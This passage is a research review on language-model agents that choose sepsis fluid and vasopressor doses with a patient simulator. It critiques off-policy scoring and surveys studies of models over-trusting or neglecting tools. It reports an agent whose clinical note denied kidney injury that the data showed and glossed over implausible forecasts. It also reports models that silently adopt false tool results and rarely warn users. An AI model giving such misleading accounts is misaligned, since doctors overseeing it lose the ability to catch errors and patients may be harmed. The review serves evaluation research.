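The rise in adherence is unsurprising because the notes contain the rules used to score it. The overdosing rule is a more independent test, although advice to aim for a MAP of 65 would also discourage a high vasopressor dose when MAP is 95.

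The study can't show whether the simulator contributed to o3's improvement, because no model received the notes without the simulator. The notes alone might have worked just as well, or o3 might have needed both. In the paper's main comparison of methods, the rows labeled "+ WM" (for world model) give the results for o3 and the other two models with both the simulator and the notes. A reader who compares these rows with the results for the models alone could easily credit the simulator with any improvement that came from the notes.

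The notes may also mislead the model. In the sample run, their criteria for septic shock require that the patient be on a vasopressor and have a MAP below 65 and a lactate above 2. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives the standard definition, which is a raised lactate and the need for a vasopressor to keep MAP at 65 or above. A patient whose MAP is 70 only because of the vasopressor is therefore still in shock, but a model that applied the notes literally would conclude that the shock was over.

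All six measures score treatment choices, not predictions of a patient's response. No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with models released in 2026, which might make better use of the forecasts.

### Scoring treatments that patients did not receive

The rule-based measures require only the model's choices. DR, WIS and WPDIS are forms of off-policy evaluation, the harder task of estimating what would have happened to patients if the model had treated them.

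The basic idea is to give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. For each patient,

weight = product over all decisions of [P(policy chooses the recorded treatment) / P(clinicians choose the recorded treatment)]

Each patient also has a return, which is the sum of the rewards along the recorded course, such as a large positive reward for surviving and a large negative one for dying. WIS is the weighted average of the returns:

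WIS = sum of (weight × return) / sum of weights

With enough patients and accurate probabilities, this average approaches the policy's true value, provided that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. However, each patient's weight is the product of the ratios at every decision, so small differences compound. Two days of treatment involve 12 decisions. If the policy is 1.2 times as likely as clinicians to choose each recorded treatment, the patient's weight is 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9. If it is 0.6 times as likely, the weight is 0.6¹² ≈ 0.002. The first patient counts as much as 4,096 patients like the second, although the ratios differ only twofold at each decision.

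The effective sample size measures how many patients really contribute:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Suppose that 5 of 100 patients each have a weight of 8.9 and the other 95 each have a weight of 0.002. The effective sample size is then about 5. If survival scores +15 and death −15, WIS is about 9 when four of the five heavily weighted patients survive and about 3 when three survive. One more death among those five would therefore change WIS by about 6, which is more than the full range of WIS scores in the table above (5.21 to 10.27).

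WPDIS is meant to reduce this problem by weighting each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. This helps little when the main reward comes at the end. The version that Wu and colleagues print can also overstate the average return, because at each step it divides by the weights of only those patients whose records are still running. Suppose two patients both survive and earn 15, one after the first step and one after the second. Their average return is 15, but the formula gives 15/2 = 7.5 for the first step and 15/1 = 15 for the second, a total of 22.5.

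This probably explains why the clinicians score 5.27 on WIS and 10.82 on WPDIS. The two scores should agree, because both estimate the same average and every weight should be 1 when the policy is the clinicians' own.

DR combines the records with a fitted model that predicts the return for any state and treatment. In its simplest form,

DR = predicted return under the policy + weighted average of (actual return − predicted return)

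The second term corrects the predictions where they disagree with the records. The estimate can still be right if either the predictions or the weights are accurate, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. But the correction uses the same kind of weights as WIS, so, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out, DR also depends on the effective sample size. The correction is mostly noise when the effective sample size is tiny.

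The DR scores in the sepsis study may have a further problem. At each step, the formula in the paper multiplies by the cumulative weight, whereas the usual method multiplies by the ratio for that step alone. With 12 ratios of 1.2, the factors would compound to 1.2⁷⁸, or about 1.5 million, instead of 1.2¹², or about 8.9. This may be only an error in the notation, and the researchers' code may be correct.

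### Are the scores believable?

Converting the scores into death rates makes them easier to judge. In training SepsisAgent, Wu and colleagues gave a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, plus small rewards for changes in lactate and organ function. The clinicians' scores fit that scale. About a third of the patients in the full dataset died, which gives an average of about 5. Ignoring the small rewards,

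death rate ≈ (1 − score / 15) / 2

This formula converts the clinicians' WIS of 5.27 to a death rate of 32%, and o3's unaided score of 9.17 to 19%. If that were right, an off-the-shelf chatbot from 2025 could prevent about four in ten sepsis deaths just by choosing fluid and vasopressor levels every four hours. That would be one of the largest advances in the history of intensive care, so the estimate is far more likely to be wrong.

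The estimates also contradict each other about the same treatment choices. When Gemini-3-Flash could consult the simulator, its WIS score rose from 9.09 to 10.01, which corresponds to a fall in the death rate from 20% to 17%, but its DR score fell from 8.17 to 4.05, which corresponds to a rise in the death rate from 23% to 37%. For all three models, the simulator raised WIS and lowered WPDIS. And o3's WPDIS scores of more than 20 are higher than a policy could earn by saving every patient, unless the small rewards added up to a large total.

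The same pattern appears in all seven untrained language models in the paper. Each has three scores, and together they beat the clinicians on 20 of the 21 and tied on the other. One of the models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, is small enough to run on a laptop. It followed the guideline rules 78% of the time, against 95% for the clinicians, and made about five times as many extreme dosing errors, yet its DR score was 7.79 against their 5.06. It is hard to believe that a small general-purpose model broke the rules this often and still saved more patients, even though breaking a guideline is sometimes right.

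A later study got the opposite result for a closely related model. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested an untrained Qwen3-4B on 500 patients from the older MIMIC-III database. On their scale, where certain death is −1 and certain survival is 1, the model's DR score was 0.18 and the clinicians' was 0.67. The two studies used different patients, rewards and prompts, so their results needn't match. The model's score is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.28 to 1.01, which includes both the clinicians' score and a perfect one.

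Pei and colleagues also report the effective sample size, which was 2.1 of the 500 patients for the untrained model. One patient carried 63% of the total weight. Wu and colleagues report neither an effective sample size nor confidence intervals, so we can't tell whether a change such as o3's DR rising from 8.32 to 8.78 is more than chance. They had more patients (725), but their estimates would be much more reliable only if their models resembled the clinicians far more closely than Qwen3-4B did.

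Even a narrow confidence interval can mislead. Pei and colleagues went on to train Qwen3-4B to imitate clinicians, then had it propose eight treatments at each step. A separate program (a "critic") picked the one with the best predicted long-term outcome. This system scored 0.88, and the interval for its lead over the clinicians was 0.09 to 0.30. But the effective sample size was 1.9, so the score came mostly from the fitted model's predictions. The intervals also leave out any error in the fitted models, because the researchers resampled patients without refitting the models.

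At a second hospital, in Beijing, the system's lead was small, and the interval included zero. When the researchers replaced the language model with a small conventional network trained to imitate clinicians, the critic improved that network's estimated value too. This suggests that most of the estimated gain came from the critic, not from the language model's knowledge of sepsis.

### Where do a language model's probabilities come from?

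All three estimates require the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment. A conventional program can list its probabilities for all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, but a chatbot just gives an answer. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they turned answers into probabilities, and the method can greatly change the results.

The simplest method gives the model's answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. A patient then counts only if the doctors did exactly what the model would have done at every step. If the doctors and the model agreed half the time, independently at each step, the chance of 12 matches in a row would be 1 in 4,096, and 725 episodes would probably contain none.

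Researchers could also give the model's answer a high probability and split the rest evenly among the other 24 treatments. If the answer gets 0.99, each disagreement with the doctors divides a patient's weight by 2,376, relative to agreeing, and if it gets 0.9, by 216. Researchers would have to choose this number themselves, because it doesn't come from the model, and their choice would determine which patients dominate the score. Another option is to put each case to the model many times and count its answers. This is more principled, but it takes many times more computation, and rare choices would still need a great many repeats.

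Pei and colleagues solved the problem for models whose internal probabilities are available. Their model must answer with one digit from 0 to 4 for the vasopressor and another for fluid. They read off the probability of each vasopressor digit, then the probability of each fluid digit given that vasopressor digit, and multiply the two. If the model gives vasopressor level 2 a probability of 0.4, and then gives fluid level 1 a probability of 0.5, the combination has a probability of 0.2.

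This works because the model answers immediately. A model that first reasons at length or consults a simulator can reach the same prescription in countless ways, and the probability of that prescription is the sum of the probabilities of each way. Researchers can estimate that sum only by running the model repeatedly.

The estimates also require probabilities for the states in the records. In the sample run, the patient's later states seem to come from the simulator, so they depend on the model's earlier choices. Wu and colleagues do not say how they connected such runs to the recorded patients, or whether they used a different procedure for the evaluation.

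### Critiques since the AI Clinician

Researchers were arguing about such scores long before anyone applied them to language models. The best-known sepsis program is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues introduced in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning to learn which choices lead to the highest total reward. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the program learned from the records of 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour blocks. The program sorts each patient into one of 750 states and suggests a dose of fluid and a dose of norepinephrine for that state. Wu and colleagues prepared their data the same way and included the AI Clinician in their comparison, where it scored higher than the clinicians on WIS (9.94 against 5.27) but lower on WPDIS (9.88 against 10.82).

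The most detailed critique appeared in the same year, and three of the five researchers behind the AI Clinician helped write it. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar program on MIMIC-III and examined the weights. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients also had unusually short records, covering 3.7 four-hour steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched the full course of treatment for only 167 patients.

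Gottesman and colleagues then scored a policy of never giving any fluid or vasopressor. On WPDIS, it appeared to beat the doctors, a random policy and the trained program. The estimate counted only patients whose doctors had given neither treatment, and these were mostly the least sick. A similar bias could be inflating the language models' scores. If a model's choices match the doctors' mainly in milder cases, its score includes the good outcomes of patients who would have done well anyway.

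*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) reports no off-policy scores because of this worry. It argues that a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients would score very well. Doctors almost never do that, so the patients most likely to die would get weights near zero, and most of the deaths would disappear from the average.

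Some of the AI Clinician's defenders accept much of this. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, denies that the method favors the program's policy by picking out the least sick patients. But it calls off-policy evaluation "a very difficult problem" and repeats the original paper's warning that WIS and its confidence intervals may be biased. It also concedes that where the program and the doctors disagree, "little inference can be drawn" about which was right. Doctors would want to know about exactly these cases, since a program that always agrees with them adds nothing.

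A larger database doesn't necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a program for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. The database had 44,894 patients, but the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of them, and the largest weight was nearly a quadrillion. The paper cites a common rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the patients. Of the sepsis results discussed here that include an effective sample size, only the one for the clinicians' own policy meets that standard.

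Even with enough patients, the records may mislead because they don't always show why doctors chose a treatment. Doctors sometimes stop a vasopressor because the patient or family has chosen comfort care, and the patient then dies. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* notes that the records do not label these decisions, so an algorithm can't distinguish them from cases where doctors stopped the drug because the patient had improved. The clinicians' 0.35% rate of extreme underdosing may therefore include some comfort care decisions, which are not errors.

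Better reporting would at least show how uncertain a score is. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) reports the effective sample size alongside WIS. It also caps each patient's weight at 1.438 to the power of the number of decisions, which is about 78 for 12 decisions. Capping introduces some bias but stops one patient from dominating the score. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies that stay close to what doctors already do, because the records contain more matches for them.

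Letting a policy treat simulated patients directly tests whether its retrospective score was right. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) did this in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, using 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator. They trained insulin-dosing programs on the simulated patients' records, either with the original timing or grouped into fixed blocks of time. With four-hour blocks, every program did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. The retrospective method uses a fitted model to predict returns, as DR does in part. Its predictions were fairly accurate for data with the original timing, but for data in blocks it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved.

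One reason is that time blocks can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Frost and colleagues looked at cases in real MIMIC-IV records where a glucose reading led to a change in insulin. Even one-hour blocks made more than 70% of the changes appear to come before the reading that prompted them. In sepsis, the same reversal could affect blood pressure and norepinephrine. Decisions for the simulated diabetes patients came at random times, unlike those for real patients, so the size of the error may not carry over to sepsis. But Wu and colleagues also used four-hour blocks, both to build the simulator and to score the models that consulted it.

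## When do models trust a simulator too much or too little?

Language models sometimes over-trust a tool, relying on its predictions more than their accuracy warrants, and sometimes neglect it. In several recent experiments, models copied a tool's wrong answer, sometimes after working out the right one themselves. In another, most models did no better, and often worse, when they could consult a simulator that was always right. Of the language-model studies below, only the one on sepsis involves drug doses. The others use trivia questions, arithmetic, puzzles and games, so they show how models tend to treat a tool's output but can't show how often a patient would get the wrong dose.

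### Chasing the next four hours

Wu and colleagues investigated why access to their sepsis simulator did not reliably improve treatment choices. They sampled 241 episodes, identified those that broke their rule against extreme overdosing, and had four emergency-medicine experts check these cases. With the simulator, o3 overdosed in 7.1% of episodes, Gemini-3-Flash in 7.8% and GPT-4.1-mini in 10.3%. SepsisAgent, which they had trained to use the simulator, overdosed in 0.8% (two episodes).

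Their explanation is that the untrained models pick the treatment with the best forecast for the next four hours, especially for blood pressure, and overlook harm that arrives later. Extra fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can deprive tissues of blood. Suppose a patient's MAP is 62 mmHg, and the simulator forecasts 66 with a little fluid and 74 with a lot (invented figures). Both options reach the target of 65. A model that picks the highest pressure will choose the larger amount and expose the patient to the risks of extra fluid for little benefit.

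This could happen even if every forecast were accurate, because a four-hour forecast includes the benefit but leaves out most of the later harm. In the published sample run, the tool returned vital signs, laboratory values and urine output but no estimate of the risk of death, which the simulator can calculate.

The percentages are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the 241 episodes contained overdoses when the models had no simulator. In their larger comparison, the same three models overdosed in 1.6–2.6% of decisions without a simulator, and only GPT-4.1-mini clearly got worse with one. Many of the overdoses therefore probably have a cause other than trust in a forecast.

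The rule is also narrower than the pattern it is meant to detect, because it counts only high vasopressor doses given when MAP is above 95 and ignores excess fluid. A model could break the rule by trying to raise blood pressure further or by failing to reduce a dose that the patient no longer needs. Wu and colleagues use the example of a patient whose MAP was 60 after a day of very high fluid volumes. They credit SepsisAgent with avoiding fluid overload in this case, but the rule would not have counted any treatment as an overdose at that pressure.

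SepsisAgent may also have had an unfair advantage, because its prompt includes the guideline notes and the other three models probably did not have them in this analysis. Here, o3 overdosed in 17 of 241 episodes. That is hard to reconcile with its total of about 20 overdoses in the whole larger comparison when it had the notes, but fits its much higher total without them. Those few lines of text may therefore explain part of the gap between o3's overdose rate of 7.1% and SepsisAgent's 0.8%.

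### Noise that looks like a treatment effect

SepsisAgent rarely overdosed patients on vasopressors, but in the sample run it trusted the simulator too much in a way the rule can't detect. It gave the 76-year-old man a very high dose of fluid largely because of his forecast lactate, even though his platelet and urine forecasts jumped implausibly. Other parts of the output have the same problem.

| | Forecast, low fluid | Forecast, medium fluid | Forecast, very high fluid | Returned after very high fluid |
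|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 50.9 | 60.6 | 81.6 | 53.7 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 113.4 | 104.8 | 118.0 | 103.2 |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | 61.2 | 38.8 | 63.0 | 58.3 |
| Oxygen in arterial blood (mmHg) | 103.3 | 127.8 | 93.7 | 132.1 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the three forecasts, the heart beats faster with more fluid, by up to 31 beats a minute. When the agent then prescribed very high fluid, the heart rate was 53.7 instead of the forecast 81.6. The patient and the treatment were the same both times, so fluid can't explain this difference of 28 beats, which is almost as large as the spread between the three forecasts.

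The medium-fluid forecast is also internally inconsistent. MAP is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the gap between systolic and diastolic, so it should be about 38.8 + 66.0 / 3 ≈ 61 mmHg, but the simulator forecast 80.7. The same calculation is off by only 5 mmHg for the readings taken before treatment. We would expect a discrepancy of 20 mmHg if the simulator drew each variable at random separately, and its network does give each variable its own mean and spread.

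The forecasts were a poor basis for choosing a treatment, whether they were random draws or means. They were probably random draws, in which case the agent mistook noise for the effect of fluid. The paper says the agent receives the mean, but elsewhere defines the forecast as a random draw. Perhaps the forecasts were means and only the patient's next state was drawn at random. But those means would be absurd, because platelets nearly quadruple between low and medium fluid.

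Picking the best of several noisy forecasts also makes the chosen treatment look better than it is. Suppose fluid had no effect on lactate, and each forecast had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L (an invented figure). The lowest of three such forecasts would on average be 0.846 × 0.5 ≈ 0.42 mmol/L too low. In the sample run, lactate turned out 0.5 mmol/L higher than the forecast used to choose the treatment. One case proves little, but the error is in the expected direction.

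The agent's written reasoning gives no sign that it noticed. It described the new values as "effective resuscitation" with "mild increases in liver enzymes", although one of the two enzymes was −10.7. Two days into treatment, the patient's MAP was 86.5 and his lactate was normal. But his creatinine had risen from 1.1 to 1.6, and his four-hour urine output had fallen from 600 to 185 mL. A creatinine rise of 0.3 within 48 hours meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury. The agent wrote that there was no evidence of kidney injury and again prescribed very high fluid. It then received a message that the patient was well enough to leave intensive care.

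### Copying a learned predictor

The closest parallel outside medicine is *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), which also gave language models a predictor learned from data. Small Qwen2.5 models sorted research papers into 40 subjects and could call a neural network that had learned to classify papers partly from the citations between them. One call returned the network's predicted subject, and another returned a score meant to warn that the prediction might be wrong.

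The largest model's answers matched the network's guess 97.6–99.2% of the time. In 83% of cases, this 7-billion-parameter model made only one call, so it did not look at both the guess and the warning. Agreement was about 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 97% for the 3-billion one and 98% for the largest. Wang and Vemuri conclude that stronger models defer more, but this is weak evidence about the strongest models, because almost all of the rise came between the two smaller models and all three are tiny by current standards. Two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, matched the network only 53% and 60% of the time.

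A model that often agrees with the network does not necessarily trust it too much. Depending on the group of papers, the network was right 30–71% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter model working alone was right only 16–42% of the time. Copying the network roughly doubled the model's accuracy. Mistral and OLMo trusted the network too little. They copied it less and were less accurate as a result, getting 32% and 36% right on papers where the network got 49% right.

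A little arithmetic shows why complete deference can be the right policy. Suppose a model choosing between two doses is right 70% of the time, a simulator is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the simulator is right is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

The model should then follow the simulator in every disagreement. If the simulator were right only 60% of the time, the same formula would give 39%, and the model should never follow it. A model that has only overall accuracy to go on should therefore treat every disagreement the same way. To do better, it needs some sign that the simulator is wrong about this patient.

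Wang and Vemuri tried to predict when to distrust the network from four clues, including the network's stated confidence. Their best estimates recovered only a sixth to a third of the accuracy a perfect chooser would have gained. They attribute the rest to deference, but the model that had the network as a tool could not have gained some of it, because the perfect chooser could use the known subjects of neighboring papers and the model had no way to look those up.

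### Wrong answers from a trusted tool

Over-trust in a tool is easier to establish when the model has answered the same question correctly without it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools: web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They secretly altered the tools' results and counted how often the false content appeared in the final answer, both overall and on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool.

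| Tool | False content adopted | Adopted despite a correct answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The code results matter most for dosing, because dosing software also returns a number. The task was arithmetic, and the false results were off by 1% to a factor of two. Half of them also had the wrong sign. The four GPT models tested solved 85–94% of the problems unaided, yet adopted the false result on about half or more of the problems they could solve. With larger errors, up to a factor of about 100, the 14 models still adopted 24.5% of the false results.

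The findings on search are more ambiguous, because believing the web over one's memory is often sensible. Every relevant search result gave the same false answer, and some facts, such as who holds an office, do change. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly. But models also replaced correct answers with false ones on facts that never change, such as which animal first orbited the Earth. Four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted about half of the false answers, and did so on 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without search.

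Some models adopted results that they had questioned in their reasoning. In the runs where two Qwen models adopted a false code result, they mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and wrote down the correct value 64–73% of the time. Across all models, only 4.2% of the answers containing false search or code results included a warning to the user. Excluding Muse, which warned users unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

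### Neglecting a perfect simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found nearly the opposite problem. They tested nine models that can process images on four interactive tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes to their goals and moving objects with a robot arm. Before each move, a model could try it in an exact copy of the task, so the simulator's forecasts were correct.

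| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to the simulator, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models improved by one or two percentage points. When Qian and colleagues required a simulation before every move, average success fell further. On a separate set of questions about images, GPT-5 never used the simulator, which was a video generator.

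Perfect forecasts can hurt performance only if models misuse them. Qian and colleagues describe models that discounted a simulated result and became more confident in a mistaken plan. Others simulated one favored idea instead of comparing several, or kept simulating without acting. GPT-4o helped classify these failures, so the proportions of each kind are less certain than the success rates.

Some of the harm may come from the rules of the experiment. In the published procedure, each simulated move uses one of a limited number of steps, so a model that must simulate every move would have only half as many real moves. Runs with more simulator calls also failed more often, but this may be because models call the simulator more when the task is harder. Similarly, a drug can look harmful because sicker patients are more likely to receive it, which is called confounding by indication.

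A model can underuse a simulator and over-trust it in the same decision. This happens when it simulates only the dose it already favors, so it has no forecasts for the alternatives, and then treats a favorable result as confirmation. SepsisAgent used its simulator better than many of these models did, by comparing three amounts of fluid.

### When the prompt gives the reliability

In most of these experiments, the models could not know how often the tool was wrong. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, removed that obstacle. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner, and the prompt gives the partner's reliability, the cost of each error and the price of checking. Each scenario has three decisions, with feedback in between. Because the rules are complete, Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at every point, as the one that minimizes

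expected cost now + expected cost of the later decisions

GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore calibrate its reliance on a simulator, at least when it is told the odds.

Many of the other models' errors came from too much caution. In 32 scenarios where an initial check was not worth its price, Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 and Gemini in 26. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later cost by only 0.046. A check is valuable only if its result could change what happens next. A medical example of an unnecessary check is measuring a patient's drug level when the dose would stay the same whatever the result.

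The models were worse at learning about a partner by working with it. In 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slight disadvantage but showed whether a particular partner was reliable. Sol made that move every time, Sonnet once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Doctors face a similar choice when they adjust treatment. If they raise fluid and vasopressor together, blood pressure may recover sooner, but they can't tell which one the patient responded to.

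### Why copy one tool and neglect another?

The studies differ in how they offered the tool, what it returned and whether a model could discover its reliability.

| Study | How the model got the tool | What the tool returned | Clues to its reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Vemuri | Prompt told it to consult tools first | A finished answer | A warning score, but no feedback |
| Yang and colleagues | Supplied for the task | Usually a finished answer | The model's own knowledge |
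| Qian and colleagues | Optional | A scene to interpret | Results of real moves |
| Chu and Huang | Reliability and prices in the prompt | A partner's work | Stated odds and feedback |
| Wu and colleagues | Optional, with instructions | Vital signs and laboratory values | The next state, apparently from the same simulator |

Models most often copied the tool's output when it could go straight into the answer, and most often neglected the tool when they had to decide whether to call it and then turn its output into a plan. This difference in how the tool was used may explain the pattern, but the studies also used different models and tasks, so they don't establish the cause.

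Comparisons within single studies provide better evidence that presentation matters. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false calculation results in different ways. The models adopted 40.2% of the results when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when they appeared as information from the user. For web search, the two rates were almost the same. The conditions also differed in whether a model could make further calls, so the label "tool" may not explain the whole gap. In Wang and Vemuri's study, Mistral rarely called the network when the instructions were in Chinese but called it readily when they were in English, and its agreement rose from 20% to 53%. Low agreement may therefore mean that a model didn't use the tool, rather than that it judged independently.

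The type of tool also affects how sure a model sounds. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence that a small Qwen model expressed in its wrong answers. On one set of trivia questions, average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training to use web search. On one set of math problems, it fell from 97% to 89% after training to run code. Xuan and colleagues argue that search returns noisy evidence that seems to support the wrong answer, while running code can expose a mistake.

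A patient simulator has features of both a calculator and a search tool. It returns exact-looking numbers, as a calculator does, but those numbers are uncertain estimates. A run without errors confirms only that the program works. A language model may therefore trust a forecast of "82.6 mmHg" as it would a calculation, when it should treat it with the doubt it would apply to a search result. None of these studies has tested this directly.

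If a simulator forecasts a MAP of 83 and a real patient's monitor later shows 77, the gap is evidence about the simulator's accuracy. In the sample run, however, both numbers apparently came from the same program, so comparing them could reveal random noise but not a systematic error, such as a tendency to exaggerate the effect of fluid.

### Which remedies work?

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on six models. One told the model to compare tool results with its own knowledge, another to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, and a third to report conflicts to the user. The table also gives accuracy when the tools worked, because a model that distrusts every tool result would adopt few errors but would also reject correct results.

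| Instruction | False search results adopted | False summaries adopted | False code results adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | Accuracy with correct summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% | 66.4% |

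Verification is the best compromise, since it reduced errors without lowering accuracy when the tool was right. Still, the models adopted 30% of the false calculations and 70% of the false search results. A second search could not help much, because it would return the same false answer. The altered code tool was easier to catch because it changed every number it printed, so a model could have tested it by asking for 2 + 2. A model could test a dosing simulator in a similar way, by asking about a treatment the patient has already had and comparing the forecast with the recorded response.

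Reliability labels had less effect. When Yang and colleagues marked false search results as "Low" reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption averaged 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "High" and 75.4% with no label. With a reliability score of 0.10, adoption was still 71.5%. A simulator that reports its uncertainty is better than one that doesn't, but a warning in the output may not change how a language model uses the forecast.

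Better information about reliability can also introduce new errors. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have inferred from the feedback. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new errors, so both models still made wrong decisions even with the correct probabilities.

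Training has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained three models on pairs of responses, rewarding the response that did not adopt a false search result. The models then adopted false results only one to five percentage points less often. Xuan and colleagues rewarded models for stating a confidence that matched their accuracy, which cut the average mismatch by up to 68% while accuracy stayed competitive. Better-matched confidence would help a doctor decide when to double-check a forecast, but it would not make the forecast more accurate.

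Models may detect errors in tool results without making full use of that information. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models, and these distinguished correct from false code results almost perfectly. Shifting that activity during an answer made the models adopt false results less often, but strong shifts also lowered accuracy when the tool was right. An arithmetic result with the wrong sign is much easier to recognize as false than a MAP forecast that is 6 mmHg too high, so a similar classifier might be much less accurate with a sepsis simulator.

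### Would a doctor catch the error?

Doctors usually reject extreme dosing advice, at least in simulations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose fluid and vasopressor doses for six sepsis patients, then saw advice from what they believed was an AI program. The researchers had written the advice and made it unsafe for two of the six patients by recommending an extreme overdose or underdose.

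The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion raises this to 92%. Of 76 unsafe recommendations, the doctors would not have stopped about 13, and for about six of those they would not have asked a senior colleague either. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

Both kinds of error matter when unsafe advice is rare. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe (an invented rate), doctors behaving this way would let through about three of the unsafe ones and block about 284 of the 980 safe ones. Blocking safe advice usually does less harm than following unsafe advice, but a program that doctors overrule this often can't help many patients.

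The doctors' final doses give a less reassuring picture. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor moved toward the advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

A doctor who starts at 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, sees advice of 0.60 and settles on 0.28 has moved a fifth of the way toward the advice, which is an influence of 0.2. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. There were so few unsafe cases that the study could have missed a real difference, but a recommendation can evidently affect a doctor who rejects it. Eye-tracking, which worked for half of the doctors, also showed no extra attention to the chart or monitor after unsafe advice.

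The experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice. The doctors had no time pressure, had already committed to a dose of their own, and saw advice that was very wrong. An agent that slightly overestimates the benefit of fluid at every step would never make a recommendation as alarming as these.

Studies of diagnosis find much stronger over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system had been right about the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. *From model failure to system harm* reports that biased AI advice lowered the diagnostic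 accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

Advice from language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians followed a language model's mistaken diagnostic advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less susceptible, but the size of that benefit is uncertain because the group was so small.

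A doctor supervising a model that uses a simulator would often lack the information needed to catch a mistake. SepsisAgent's explanation of its fluid choice reads like a competent clinical note, but a doctor would have to open the raw output to find the negative liver enzyme value. The low rate of warnings that Yang and colleagues measured makes this worse, because a conflict may appear in a model's reasoning but not in the recommendation the doctor reads.

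## Does training a model inside the simulator help?

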